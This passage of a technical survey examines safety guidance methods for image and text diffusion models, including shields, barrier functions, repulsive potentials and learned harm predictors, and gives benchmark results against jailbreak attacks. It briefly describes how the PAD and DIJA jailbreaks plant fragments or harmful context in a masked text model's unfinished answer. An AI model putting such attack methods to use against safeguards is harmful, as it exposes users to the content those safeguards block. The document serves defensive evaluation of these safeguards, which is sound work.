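Kirchhof, Thornton and colleagues (2024), in *Shielded Diffusion*, use stored images for a narrower purpose. They want a model to avoid reproducing particular pictures, or to avoid repeating itself when a user asks for several images. Their method, sparse repellency or SPELL, surrounds each stored image y_n with a shield, a ball of radius r. Whenever the denoiser's guess D(x) falls inside a shield, the sampler moves it straight out to the edge:

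D_new = D + Σ max(0, r/|D − y_n| − 1) (D − y_n).

The correction is exactly zero outside every shield. Kirchhof and colleagues started from the h-transform, with "outside all shields" as the safe outcome, but found the exact term intractable. They also tried treating the finished image as a Gaussian centred on D(x), which gives a softer push. They struggled to tune it because the right strength depends on the unknown probability of the shielded region. The Safe Denoiser uses a constant, η, in place of much the same unknown information.

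If no shields overlap, the radius rule guarantees that the corrected guess lies outside all of them. If the rule stays active until the last step, when the guess becomes the finished image, the finished image also lies outside them. The guarantee does not hold where shields overlap, and a guess midway between two stored images can receive equal and opposite pushes that cancel.

The rule doesn't account for probabilities, though. With a shield of radius 1 around −1 and a² = 0.5, the pixel's guess at x = 0 is 0.60. This is outside the shield, so the rule makes no correction, even though the chance of harm is 20%. At x = −1, the rule moves the guess from −0.62 to 0, but the correct value is 1. Under the deterministic sampler, the 20% of runs that would have ended at −1 instead end at 0, a value on the edge of the shield that the model never produces. In practice, Kirchhof and colleagues often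 multiply the push by 1.6, which gets runs out of the shields sooner.

The largest test in the SPELL paper shielded all 1.2 million training images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Without SPELL, 7.60% of 50,000 generated images fell within the chosen radius of a training image, and the examples shown in the paper are near copies. SPELL reduced this share to 0.16% but raised the time per image from 2.43 to 13.54 seconds, mostly because the sampler has to search for nearby training images during generation. A faster search setting took 4.63 seconds per image and left 1.08% within the radius.

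Rejection sampling is a strong alternative to SPELL here. At a failure rate of 7.60%, it would generate only 1.08 images on average for each one kept, although Kirchhof and colleagues dismiss it as wasteful. It would also need just one search per finished image, and its result would be exact. SPELL makes more sense when most runs head for a shield, as can happen when a user asks for many different images from one prompt.

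### Can a few hundred images represent "unsafe"?

A negation set can define the harm of copying almost completely, because an image is unacceptable if it is too close to a particular stored image. It defines nudity less well, since two nude images may have little in common except what they depict. Kirchhof and colleagues observe that distance in their model's compressed space mostly reflects colour and composition. They suggest measuring it in a space organised by meaning, but leave that to future work. The Safe Denoiser also compares compressed images by plain distance, so an unsafe image with an unfamiliar layout may be far from everything in the set.

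Kim and colleagues tried to stop a face-generating model from producing female faces by storing 1,000 photographs of women from another face collection. The Safe Denoiser reduced the share of generated faces that a classifier labelled female from 64.0% to 55.6%. Sparse repellency reduced it to 53.1% but made the images visibly worse. Exact conditioning would have reduced it to zero. One likely reason the Safe Denoiser's effect was so small is that its weight was too low. With η at 0.05 and the same kernel, the weight could not exceed 0.05, while the overall odds of a female face were 1.78.

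The opposite error appeared when Kim and colleagues removed the Chihuahua class from an ImageNet model, using photographs of Chihuahuas as the negation set. A classifier recognised 68% of the Chihuahuas from the original model and none from the protected one, but its accuracy on the other 999 classes fell from 76% to 14%. When the request is for a teapot, the chance of a Chihuahua is close to zero, so the exact correction is also close to zero and should leave the image almost unchanged. With sparse repellency, accuracy on the other classes was 1%, though Kim and colleagues had chosen a very large radius of 300 for it. They present the result as a success for the Safe Denoiser, but it is a success only in comparison with sparse repellency. They report the Chihuahua accuracy in the main text and the accuracy on the other classes in an appendix.

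More examples help, at least at first. With SAFREE, attack success fell as Kim and colleagues increased the negation set from 200 images to about 500. The repulsion rule also matters. With SLD and the same 515 images, the rule in *Safety-Guided Flow* reduced attack success on MMA-Diffusion to 29.7%, compared with 48.1% for the Safe Denoiser. The Safe Denoiser evidently did not use all the useful information in the stored images.

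### Stored examples for text

Some language models also use diffusion, with masking in place of noise. They start from a row of masked positions and fill them in over many steps, predicting at each step a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) at every position. If each token is written as a list of zeros with a single 1, the average of many possible texts is a table of probabilities. This is what the network predicts, so the safe-denoiser identity also holds for these models.

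*The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (Yusuf, Jiang and Park, May 2026) applies it with stored unsafe texts. In the exact calculation, a stored text has positive weight only if it could have produced the current partial text, which requires it to match every token revealed so far. Because the negation set is finite, after a few steps the model's text differs somewhere from every stored text, and all the weights are zero. The Safety-Aware Denoiser (SAD) therefore gives mismatches a small positive weight and averages the evidence over the length of the text. With images, the weights come from a Gaussian, which never reaches exactly zero, so the same lack of coverage is harder to notice.

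Yusuf and colleagues also assume that unsafe data are much rarer than safe data. They reason that developers filter web text before training, and they recommend retraining where the assumption fails. The identity holds without this assumption, and rarity does not justify a constant η. If only 1% of the pixel's outcomes were unsafe instead of 20%, every η in the table would be about 25 times smaller, but the largest would still be 17 times the smallest. The relevant rate for a given request is how common harm is after that prompt. In their test with toxic prompts, 38.4% of the unprotected continuations from one model, MDLM, were unsafe.

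SAD reduced that rate to 32.6%, and it reduced the rate for a larger model, LLaDA, from 19.8% to 14.8%. The safety classifier Llama Guard judged the outputs. These results used stored texts from the same dataset as the test prompts. With texts from two other datasets, the rates were 32.8% and 33.4% for MDLM and 17.6% and 16.0% for LLaDA. In a separate test of set size, the reduction for MDLM grew from 3.0 percentage points with 100 texts to 6.6 with 1,000, then shrank to 5.0 with 5,000. Yusuf and colleagues attribute the decline to irrelevant texts that dilute the weights of the relevant ones. A sound estimate of D_unsafe should improve with more samples, so if the decline is real, the method is not converging on the exact correction.

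SAD's benefit against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training, depended on the attack. On the instruction-tuned LLaDA, SAD lowered the success rate of PAD, which plants fragments such as "Step 1" throughout the unfinished answer, from 45.6% to 29.6%. It lowered the success rate of DIJA, which surrounds the gaps the model must fill with harmful text, only from 59.5% to 57.4%.

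On ordinary jailbreak prompts, SAD barely changed the attack success rate, from 4.6% to 4.2%, but cut the refusal rate from 87.4% to 6.6%. If refusals count as safe answers, exact conditioning would have raised the refusal rate slightly, to about 92%. SAD instead replaced most refusals with other answers, greatly changing the balance among safe outputs. Yusuf and colleagues describe SAD as an empirical approximation and "not a safety certificate".

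*The Tokens Strike Back*, a follow-up from October 2026, tries to make the correction more selective. Its method, SADDER, applies SAD only at positions where the network's internal representation is closer to the average for harmful answers than to the average for safe ones. By the accompanying theorem, the result is exact if the strength at each position equals the posterior odds of harm there. Yusuf and colleagues acknowledge that their on-off gate substitutes for those odds without a guarantee.

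They compared the methods on the base version of LLaDA, with 600 prompts from each of two datasets:

| Method | Unsafe, RealToxicityPrompts | Unsafe, BeaverTails | Model calls per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 38.6% | 38.6% | 32 |
| SAD | 32.4% | 27.1% | 32 |
| SADDER | 29.4% | 29.9% | 32 |
| Best of eight | 19.0% | 18.6% | 256 |

SADDER's advantage is clearer on harmless prompts. Without protection, the perplexity of the text generated from these prompts, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts it, was 17.5. With the settings used for RealToxicityPrompts, it rose to 30.0 under SAD but only 18.4 under SADDER. But on another model, Dream, SAD left fewer unsafe texts than SADDER on both datasets. On the instruction-tuned Dream, PAD attacks succeeded 51.7% of the time without protection and 52.7% with either method alone. Running SAD on every position first and SADDER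 afterwards reduced the success rate to 42.7%.

Best of eight, a method closely related to rejection sampling, generates eight complete texts and keeps the one a reward model scores highest. It was the safest method in the table on both datasets, with almost no loss of quality on harmless prompts, but it needs eight times the computation.

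## Steering with barrier functions and feedback rules

Sparse repellency keeps the denoiser's guess at least a fixed distance from each stored picture, however likely harm is. This resembles an approach used in control engineering. The h-transform also solves a control problem, but it aims for a particular distribution of finished images, while robotics engineers usually require only that the system never leave a set of safe states. They describe this set with a barrier function b, which is positive at safe states and negative at unsafe ones. A set is invariant if a system that starts inside it stays inside.

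### Paths through a maze

Diffusion models can plan a robot's movements as well as generate images. The sampler turns random noise into a path to the goal, represented as a list of positions. For a round obstacle, the barrier function b is a position's squared distance from the obstacle's centre minus the obstacle's squared radius. It is as easy to compute for a noisy path as for a finished one.

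Let v be the velocity with which the sampler is about to move the noisy path. The barrier condition is

∇b · v + κ b ≥ 0,

where the gain κ is a positive constant. At the boundary b is zero, so the condition stops b from falling any further. Deeper inside the safe set b may fall, but only by a limited fraction per unit of time. If v breaks the condition, the sampler replaces it with the nearest velocity that satisfies it. This is a small optimisation problem called a quadratic program, and for a single constraint the answer is a formula:

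v_new = v + max(0, −∇b · v − κ b) ∇b / |∇b|².

*SafeDiffuser* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) solves this problem at every denoising step for every position on the path. The starting noise almost always breaks some constraint, so the path also has to enter the safe set before the run ends. Where b is negative, the condition makes b rise in proportion to the violation. With a constant gain, the violation shrinks exponentially, so a tiny violation remains after a finite run. In a maze with added obstacles, the remaining violations were below one millionth, compared with almost 1 for the unprotected planner. The task score fell from 1.02 to about 0.8, but the size of the drop is uncertain because scores varied widely between runs.

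A hard constraint can also trap a path, because a position stuck against an obstacle early in the run can't pass through it later. Xiao and colleagues therefore offer two variants that start with a loose constraint and tighten it. They acknowledge that their method needs constraints with a continuous gradient, and that the constraints are unknown for some tasks.

*Constrained Diffusers for Safe Planning and Control* (Zhang, Papachristodoulou and colleagues, 2025) defines its target as the distribution closest to the model's own, in KL divergence, among those that satisfy the constraint. If every sample has to satisfy the constraint, this target is exact conditioning, but the paper's three algorithms only approximate it. The first projects each noisy path onto the nearest permitted one, and in a two-dimensional demonstration its samples bunched along the boundary. The second, a primal-dual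 method, penalizes violations and increases the penalty's weight while they persist. The third, an augmented Lagrangian method, adds a quadratic penalty to the weighted one. If the constraint applies only to the average violation, paths well inside the boundary gain probability relative to other safe paths.

These are the results in the smaller of two mazes:

| Method | Total violation | Distance from the unprotected path | Seconds per step |
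|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 7.316 | 0 | 0.0016 |
| SafeDiffuser | 0.000 | 42.8 | 0.1208 |
| Projection | 0.000 | 10.2 | 0.0107 |
| Primal-dual | 0.013 | 9.8 | 0.0017 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 0.002 | 9.8 | 0.0018 |

Projection was as safe as SafeDiffuser here, ran about eleven times faster and changed the path less. In the larger maze, all four methods moved the path about the same distance. Later planners combine barriers with other controllers. In *D-SafeMPC*, Sayar, Daş and colleagues (2026) add a controller that plans several moves ahead and refines the path at each denoising step. They tested the combined planner on a physical robot arm.

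### Safe endings in the wrong proportions

Invariance differs from exact conditioning even when b is known perfectly. When the one-pixel image has a standard normal distribution, the deterministic sampler leaves every starting value unchanged. If values below −0.84 count as unsafe, 20% of runs are harmful, and b can be set to x + 0.84. The barrier rule leaves the safe runs alone and moves every unsafe run up to the boundary, so one finished pixel in five ends at −0.84 or slightly below it. Exact conditioning would instead multiply the probability of every safe value by 1.25. The share of pixels above zero would then rise from 50% to 62.5%, whereas it stays at 50% under the barrier rule.

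In the earlier example of 60 beach scenes, 30 portraits and 10 nudes, a rule like this would keep the beach scenes and portraits, preserving their two-to-one ratio, and turn the nudes into images that only just pass. A tenth of the output would then be borderline, where an error in b does the most harm.

A fixed safe set also works poorly for noisy images, since many runs that look unsafe early will end safely. Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti (2026), in *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions*, address this by adding slack to b, so that the permitted region starts wide enough to contain the starting noise and narrows to the safe set by the last step. They tested this on a model that generates images of bedrooms, using constraints they could specify pixel by pixel, such as a particular window in a particular place. Every image satisfied its constraint, but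 diversity in the rest of the picture, measured by the Vendi score, fell from 7.35 to about 6.65. Gadginmath and colleagues attribute this loss to the window that all the images share.

The safety guarantee requires the barrier function and the sampler to use the same space. In Stable Diffusion, a constraint on pixels has to pass through the decoder, so the guarantee holds only up to the decoder's error. The theorem also assumes that the sampler meets the exact condition at each step, but the algorithm enforces a linear approximation of it.

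Fresh noise at each step also makes safety harder to guarantee. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (Clark and Fan, 2023) uses a toy example to refute a 2021 theorem that a common barrier condition keeps a randomly driven system safe with probability one. Gadginmath and colleagues avoid this problem because a computer generates the sampler's noise, so their rule can calculate each push after the noise is drawn.

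Their published gain can still disturb runs that are already safe. With steps of length 0.005, it limits the fall in b to 0.25% per step, far less than ordinary noise would move it. If the normal pixel starts at 0 and receives unit noise for 200 such steps, the rule cancels most of each large downward draw, and the pixel ends at 4.3 on average, a value the original model almost never produces. The bedroom tests avoid this drift because each barrier peaks at the wanted colour.

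Gadginmath and colleagues also use the size of the pushes to bound the KL divergence from the original model. The proof treats each push as fixed, although it depends on the noise just drawn. If the rule places some runs exactly on the boundary, as it does with a high gain, the divergence can be infinite while the bound stays finite. They acknowledge that the smallest push at each step does not necessarily give the smallest change over the whole run.

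Exact conditioning gives a stronger result than invariance and needs a simpler definition of safety. Jaiswal and Farooque's method needs only a yes-or-no verdict on finished samples, without a gradient or a rule for noisy samples. However, exact conditioning requires the model to have some chance of producing a safe sample, as Guo and colleagues assume. A barrier rule can work even if the model has no such chance, but it may then force the sampler to an image the model would never have made.

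### A repulsive potential from stored images

Nobody can write down a barrier function for nudity, even on finished images. *Safety-Guided Flow (SGF)*, an oral presentation at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, tries to apply the barrier argument to a negation set instead. Kim, Kim and Park start from the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures how far apart two collections are by comparing average similarities. For one image x and N stored images y_1, …, y_N, its square is

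E(x) = k(x, x) + (1/N²) Σ k(y_i, y_j) − (2/N) Σ k(x, y_i),

where k(x, y) = exp(−|x − y|²/2σ²) is the similarity of two images and σ is its bandwidth. The first two terms are constant, so moving uphill on E lowers the average similarity to the stored images. The gradient is

∇E(x) = (2Z/σ²) (x − Σ w_i y_i),

where Z is the average of k(x, y_i) and the weights w_i are proportional to k(x, y_i) and sum to one. In practice, the sampler evaluates this gradient at the denoiser's guess and adds a multiple of it.

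With the same bandwidth, the implemented Safe Denoiser pushes in the direction of the bracketed expression. Kim, Kim and Park conclude that the Safe Denoiser follows the same gradient up to a positive factor. That factor is constant, because the implementation multiplies the bracket by ηZ, which makes the correction (ησ²/2) ∇E whenever it is switched on. Any gain from Safety-Guided Flow must therefore come from its bandwidth, strength or timing. Safety-Guided Flow sets the bandwidth from the distances to a few nearby stored images, while the Safe Denoiser keeps it fixed.

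The MMD gradient matches sparse repellency, the method of *Shielded Diffusion*, much less closely. A suitable bandwidth makes the two pushes equally strong at one chosen distance, but only if the shield's push is not too strong. For example, suppose the shield has radius 1, both strength constants are 1, and the pushes match at distance 0.5. At distance 0.1 from the stored image, sparse repellency pushes with strength 0.90 and the MMD gradient with strength 0.11. At distance 0.9, the strengths are 0.10 and 0.77. The MMD push is zero at the stored image itself, where the guess is most clearly unsafe.

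Safety-Guided Flow nevertheless lowers attack success rates with the same 515 stored images. Combined with SAFREE, its rate was 5.1% on Ring-A-Bell, versus 12.7% for the Safe Denoiser, or four images instead of ten on the benchmark's 79 prompts. The rates were 16.4% versus 20.7% on UnlearnDiff and 42.3% versus 46.9% on MMA-Diffusion. The gains were larger with SLD, where the rate on UnlearnDiff fell from 52.6% to 35.3%, in addition to the drop on MMA-Diffusion described above.

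Kim, Kim and Park also tested whether the method reduces copying, which a negation set defines better than it defines nudity. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on a small photograph collection until it reproduced its training images, then used those images as the negation set. The method lowered the 95th percentile of similarity between generated and training images from 0.437 to 0.328.

### The barrier theorem and its assumptions

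To justify strong early guidance, Kim, Kim and Park study a deterministic sampler,

dx/du = f(u, x) + β(u) ∇E(x),

where f is the model's own drift, β is the strength of the push and time u runs from noise to image. They suppose that some barrier function b exists and make two assumptions about the layer where |b| ≤ δ:

- The push points into the safe set: ∇b · ∇E ≥ μ for some positive constant μ.
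- The model's drift across the boundary is small: |∇b · f| ≤ L |b|.

Here L may vary with time, but a constant is enough to show the result. If the run starts at x_0 and

e^(LU) b(x_0) + μ ∫₀^U e^(L(U − r)) β(r) dr ≥ δ,

then b is at least δ at time U. A further assumption, that the unguided sampler never leaves the safe set after U, allows the guidance to stop there.

Kim, Kim and Park list the alignment assumption as a limitation. It is easy to satisfy when the stored examples are the only unsafe images, as with the two-outcome pixel. With nudity, μ has to be a positive lower bound along the whole boundary. But the push fades rapidly with distance from the stored images, so it almost disappears around any kind of nudity missing from the collection. Opposite pushes can also cancel between two stored images, as with sparse repellency.

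The drift assumption, which Kim, Kim and Park call strong, requires the model's drift across the boundary to be exactly zero at b = 0. An unguided run could then never cross between safe and unsafe, so the starting noise would already decide the outcome. This also makes the further assumption about stopping redundant.

The two-outcome pixel violates the drift assumption if the boundary is at zero. At a² = 0.5 and x = 0, the deterministic drift is 0.42, towards the more common value of +1. If +1 were the unsafe value, as for a prompt that usually leads to harm, this drift would carry the pixel across the boundary to the unsafe side. Moving the boundary to another fixed value doesn't help, because the line that separates the two outcomes moves from −0.84 at the start to 0 at the end.

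Kim, Kim and Park defend the assumption by arguing that a run reaches the unsafe region only near the end, when the denoiser makes small changes. But the theorem requires small drift during the early window, when they want to apply the guidance. It also requires the run to stay in the boundary layer, whereas generation starts from pure noise.

The claim that earlier guidance is better comes from the exponential in the integral. With L = 2 and U = 1, a push at the start counts 7.4 times as much as the same push at the end, so moving a fixed total amount of guidance earlier makes the inequality easier to satisfy. But the inequality is only a sufficient condition that assumes the worst permitted drift, so a run that fails it may still end safely.

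The proof also contains a sign error. It uses |∇b · f| ≤ L |b| to claim that the drift changes b at a rate of at least L b. This holds when b is negative, but the lower bound is −L b when b is positive. In the worst case, the drift then pulls the run back towards the boundary and undoes early pushes. With L = 2, a push at the start has only 0.14 times the effect of one at the end. Pushing earlier is therefore better only until the run crosses to the safe side, after which pushing later is better. A run that starts unsafe has to pass through both regions to reach the margin δ. Kim, Kim and Park's experiments do favour early guidance, but the theorem does not explain why.

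### Decoupled Safety Control

*Decoupled Safety Control*, from October 2026, uses measurements taken during the run instead of a potential or a barrier. It is an add-on to SLD or SAFREE that determines at each step whether and how to strengthen their correction.

The method first takes noise predictions that the safeguard has already computed. With SLD, the evidence of harm is ε_c − ε_S, the difference between the predictions for the user's prompt and for the safety concept. The evidence of what to preserve is ε_c − ε_∅, the effect of the user's prompt. With SAFREE, the prediction for the filtered prompt replaces ε_S in the first difference and ε_c in the second.

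The method then compares directions by the cosine of the angle between them. A candidate correction has high "unsafe pressure" if it points the same way as the evidence of harm. Its entanglement is how much it overlaps with the direction to preserve. A preservation score measures how well that direction agrees with the evidence of what to preserve. A coverage score measures how much of the image the correction affects.

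The sampler uses these scores to choose between two routes. One applies the correction in full. The other, the balanced route, first removes some or all of the part that lies along the direction to preserve. A route qualifies if its preservation score is at least 0.80, its entanglement at most 0.56 and its coverage at least 0.08, and the sampler takes the qualifying route with the most unsafe pressure. If neither qualifies, the sampler takes the ordinary SLD or SAFREE step. During the last 28% of the steps, the added correction fades to 15% of its strength.

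Decoupled Safety Control is a tuned feedback rule with no control guarantee. It has no safe set and no inequality that the next state must satisfy, and its paper makes no theorem-level claims, according to the paper's checklist. A barrier rule must supply a push whenever a run reaches the boundary of the safe set, but Decoupled Safety Control withdraws its added push when harmful and harmless content overlap too much, which may be where the user most needs protection.

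The scores do not estimate the odds of harm either. A cosine ignores length, but in the two-outcome pixel, only the size of the difference between the ordinary and unsafe predictions indicates how likely harm is, because its sign is the same at every x. With thousands of elements, directions carry more information, but the thresholds still don't correspond to particular probabilities.

As an empirical method, it performs very well. Its developers fixed the thresholds on prompts separate from the test sets and used the same values throughout. These are the attack success rates:

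| Method | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiff | MMA-Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLD + Safety-Guided Flow | 22.8% | 35.3% | 29.7% |
| SLD + Decoupled Safety Control | 8.9% | 6.0% | 16.9% |
| SAFREE + Safety-Guided Flow | 5.1% | 16.4% | 42.3% |
| SAFREE + Decoupled Safety Control | 2.5% | 13.7% | 16.7% |

SAFREE alone let through 27.8% of the Ring-A-Bell attacks, or 22 images, and the add-on reduced this to two. Safety-Guided Flow let through four, a difference from the add-on that chance could explain. The advantage on MMA-Diffusion is statistically clear, with a 95% confidence interval of 22 to 29 percentage points for the difference when SAFREE is used. Human annotators found a larger gap, 47.9% against 13.1%. The add-on also worked with SAFREE on Stable Diffusion 3, where it cut the Ring-A-Bell rate from 27.8% to 3.8%. It adds about 3% to SAFREE's running time.

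Each stage's contribution is harder to isolate because the method's five stages depend heavily on one another. Replacing any one of them with SAFREE's default raised the MMA-Diffusion rate from 16.7% to between 39.4% and 49.2%, which lost more than half of the total gain. The reported correction grows with unsafe pressure and shrinks as the preservation score rises. This confirms that the rule runs as designed, but it does not show that unsafe pressure predicts a harmful image.

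The gains on CoPro's seven categories of harm depend more on whether a classifier or human annotators judge the images. With SAFREE, the classifier's average probability of an inappropriate image fell by 42%, from 0.153 to 0.088, while the annotators' average fell by 18%, from 0.130 to 0.107.

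## Learned harm predictors and hard constraints

Exact conditioning needs an estimate of h, the probability that the current noisy image will end up as a safe finished image. The scores in Decoupled Safety Control do not provide this estimate. Detectors such as NudeNet work only on finished images, so a safety method has to use their outputs to estimate h for a noisy one. Running the detector on the denoiser's estimate of the finished image takes the least compute. Training a new network, on noised images or on the model's own sampling runs, takes more compute but approximates h more closely.

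### A classifier applied to the average image

Let g be a classifier's probability that a clean image is safe. If the classifier is right, h is the average of g over all the clean images that could have produced x. The shortcut evaluates g once, at D(x), which is the average of those images. The two numbers are equal if g is linear, but a good classifier is far from linear because it stays near 0 on one side of a boundary and near 1 on the other.

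Suppose the classifier for the two-outcome pixel is g(y) = 1/(1 + exp(−10y)). It gives +1 a 99.995% probability of being safe and −1 a 0.005% probability, so it is practically perfect on finished images. At a² = 0.5 the shortcut gives:

| Noisy pixel x | Average image D | True chance of safety | Classifier at D | Exact ∇ log h | Push from the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.62 | 0.19 | 0.002 | 2.29 | 8.73 |
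| 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.998 | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| +1 | 0.97 | 0.985 | 0.9999 | 0.04 | 0.00005 |

At x = 0, the run has a one-in-five chance of harm, but the average image looks safe, and the push is 25 times too weak. At x = −1, the push is almost four times too strong. Early in generation, at a² = 0.01 and x = −1, the classifier's estimate of the chance of safety is 99.5%, when the true chance is 77%. Testing the classifier on finished images would not reveal these errors.

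Na, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, call this shortcut Safe Data Guidance and use it as a baseline. They tested it on a two-dimensional Gaussian in which the probability of being safe falls off smoothly around a chosen point. With the correct safety function, the samples moved to the right region. With a function that ranked all points in the same order but had a different shape, the samples were further from the true conditional distribution. Many detectors likewise produce scores that rank images well but aren't probabilities. Even with the correct function, the shortcut's push for this Gaussian is 1 + s² times the exact one, so it is nearly twice as strong as it should be early in generation.

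Their own method, Safe Text Embedding Guidance (STG), applies the gradient to the prompt. Stable Diffusion turns the prompt into a list of vectors, the text embedding c, before using it. At a denoising step, STG computes how the classifier's value at the predicted clean image would change with c and moves the embedding uphill:

c_new = c + ρ ∇_c g(D(x | c)),

where ρ is the step size. The network then denoises with c_new. The sampler therefore always follows one of the model's own predictions, for a slightly different prompt, and in the Gaussian test it coped better with the misshapen safety function.

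However, STG does not condition the model on safety. Na and colleagues show that, to first order in ρ, their method replaces h with exp(ρ ∇_c g · ∇_c log p_t(x | c)). This quantity isn't the probability of a safe final sample, and it can exceed 1. Their derivation also lets the shifted embedding vary with x when taking the gradient, whereas the sampler holds it fixed. The theorem therefore describes a slightly different method from the one the sampler implements, so the support for STG is its empirical results.

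These are the results on 95 nudity prompts from Ring-A-Bell. The similarity column compares each image with the one the unprotected model makes from the same noise, and 1 means identical.

| Method | Attack success | Similarity | Seconds per four images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 92% | – | 15.8 |
| SLD | 24% | 0.65 | 22.7 |
| SAFREE | 64% | 0.73 | 23.2 |
| STG, light setting | 21% | 0.90 | 23.9 |
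| STG, strong setting | 8% | 0.84 | 50.8 |

STG removes at least as much nudity as SLD while changing the images less, but it needs 45 gigabytes of graphics memory, compared with 8 for the unprotected model. Half-precision arithmetic reduces STG's requirement to 23 gigabytes. A bigger concern is that NudeNet is used both to steer the images and to score them, so any nudity it misses counts as a success.

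The violence tests avoid this problem because CLIP supplies the guidance and GPT-4o judges the images. On Ring-A-Bell's violence prompts, STG raised the share of acceptable images from 4% to 77% on SDXL and from 12% to 68% on Stable Diffusion 3. Roughly a quarter of the SDXL images and a third of the Stable Diffusion 3 images were still violent.

In *Towards SFW sampling for diffusion models via external conditioning*, Carvajal Reyes, Fontbona and Tobar (2025) adjust the predicted clean image and leave the prompt unchanged. They assume a "harmfulness density" p_h and move the prediction down the gradient of log p_h. In practice, p_h is the CLIP similarity between the predicted image and a phrase such as "violence and nudity". They apply the adjustment only when the similarity is at least 0.23, with a fixed strength of 75.

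Even if p_h were the true chance of harm q, this would not be the exact correction. Since h = 1 − q,

∇ log h = −[q/(1 − q)] ∇ log q.

The factor in brackets is the posterior odds of harm, which the method replaces with a constant, as negative prompting does. The threshold limits the damage from this replacement by leaving images that look harmless unchanged.

On I2P prompts tagged as sexual, violent or harassing, NudeNet found nudity in 15.9% of unprotected images and 5.3% of protected ones. The figure was 4.0% for ESD, a method that retrains the model to erase a concept. The reduction is more convincing because the network used for guidance is different from the one used to detect nudity. Results for inappropriate content in general were weaker. The Q16 classifier flagged 30.8% of unprotected images and 26.6% of images protected using the phrase "violence and nudity". When Carvajal Reyes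 and colleagues instead used the list of concepts from Stable Diffusion's own safety filter, all of them sexual, the flagged share rose to 35.9%. They suggest that the guidance lowered image quality and that damaged images can look disturbing.

### A predictor trained on noised images

A network can learn h directly from clean images labeled 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe. It is trained to predict each image's label from a noisy version x and the noise level. As with the denoiser, the best prediction under squared error is an average, in this case of the labels of the clean images compatible with x, and this average is h.

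A few labels may be enough for a simple concept. *Censored Sampling of Diffusion Models Using 3 Minutes of Human Feedback* (2023) describes an MNIST test in which the unwanted images were sevens with a crossbar, about 12% of the model's output. People labelled around 100 images in under two minutes, and the researchers used these labels to train an ensemble of predictors that take the noise level as an input. A predictor that ignored the noise level performed poorly.

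Jaiswal and Farooque train a small network in this way for each constraint and leave the diffusion model unchanged. Their main finding is about the length of the push, which should be larger where a good ending is less likely, since ∇ log h = ∇h/h. Several guidance methods rescale the gradient to a fixed length, which discards this information.

To measure the loss, Jaiswal and Farooque used a model of CIFAR-10 photographs and two constraints that a program can check, enough red pixels and a bright upper half. They kept the direction of every push but gave all samples at a given noise level the same push length, equal to the original average. The share of images that met the constraint fell from 99.0% to 80.6% for red pixels and from 99.7% to 82.5% for brightness. Across three separately trained classifiers, the loss ranged from 17.0 to 18.5 percentage points, while FID barely changed. Making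 the length proportional to 1/h while keeping the same average recovered 35% to 46% of the loss for red pixels and 60% to 69% for brightness. The equal-length rule also did worse in all 26 further configurations, by 1.1 to 22.4 points.

This is the most direct experimental evidence that a safety weight should vary with the risk. The comparison changes only how the sampler divides a fixed amount of guidance among samples, so neither a better classifier nor stronger guidance can explain the gain.

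The same study comes unusually close to testing exact conditioning by comparing guided images with the unguided images that happened to pass the check, which are exact samples from the conditioned model. For the red-pixel constraint, FID against real photographs that met the constraint was 48.4 for the exact samples and 48.8 for guidance at scale 2, where 97.2% of the images passed. For the brightness constraint, FID was 42.4 for the exact samples and 39.2 for guidance, where 99.5% passed.

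This agreement did not hold under stronger guidance. At scales 5 and 15, every image passed the red-pixel test, but FID rose to 58.2 and 93.1, respectively. With fixed-length pushes at scale 5, FID was 187.0, and many images became a red field with a small object in it. A 100% success rate is therefore little evidence that a method has preserved the balance among acceptable images.

The learned gradient still only roughly matches the true one. On MNIST, Jaiswal and Farooque compared it with an estimate from simulated runs and found an average cosine of 0.47 to 0.54 between the two, an angle of about 60 degrees. Noise in the simulated estimate may explain part of the disagreement.

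The method also works on larger models, but less well. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, it raised the share of images that met a greyscale constraint from 7.2% to 60.0%. It reached that figure only at a guidance scale of 75, which put the sampler far from the exact transform. A classifier with fixed-length pushes reached 65.1% at its best setting. Jaiswal and Farooque therefore do not claim that varying the length helps in latent diffusion models.

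On a model that generates small molecules, the constraint was a filter on weight and hydrogen bonding of the kind chemists use to screen drug candidates:

| Guidance scale | Molecules passing | Distinct molecules |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.3% | 98.0% |
| 2 | 88.7% | 92.4% |
| 10 | 96.8% | 83.2% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 63.2% |

The filter itself does not cause the repetition at high scales. A slower method, which chooses among several candidates at each step, reached 96.0% with 97.8% distinct molecules. However, the 97.8% comes from half as many molecules, which makes repeats less likely.

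Separately trained predictors can be combined by adding their gradients. This is exact only if the labels they predict are independent given the noisy image, at every noise level. Two properties of a molecule may nearly meet this condition, but related harms such as gore and violence clearly do not.

### Conditioning the data or the model

Training a harm predictor on noised photographs gives the h-function of the data, but exact conditioning requires the h-function of the model's own runs. Jaiswal and Farooque prove that the difference between the two at a point x is the average, over the model's runs from x, of the score error multiplied by the gradient of the data's h-function.

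In their measurements with 1,000 denoising steps, the red-pixel predictor had the same calibration error, 0.051, on noised photographs and on the model's own runs. With 100 steps, the model's images became redder, and the share with enough red pixels rose from 31.5% to 46.0%. The predictor's error on the model's runs tripled to 0.155, while its error on photographs hardly changed. Guidance at scale 2 still had a success rate of 99.5%, so the mismatch did little to reduce it in this case.

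Prompts make the problem more serious for safety, because a predictor trained on labelled photographs gives the risk for pictures in general, and an adversarial prompt can make the risk much higher. In the earlier example, the prompt raises the pixel's chance of harm from 20% to 80%, and the exact push at a² = 0.5 and x = 0 is 2.26. A predictor that doesn't take the prompt into account gives 0.57, a quarter of the required push.

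Noised data takes less computation to produce, since one labelled picture yields training examples at every noise level without running the diffusion model. In the MNIST comparison, a method that learned from the model's own runs used 5 million network calls to obtain 5,000 outcomes.

### Learning from the model's own runs

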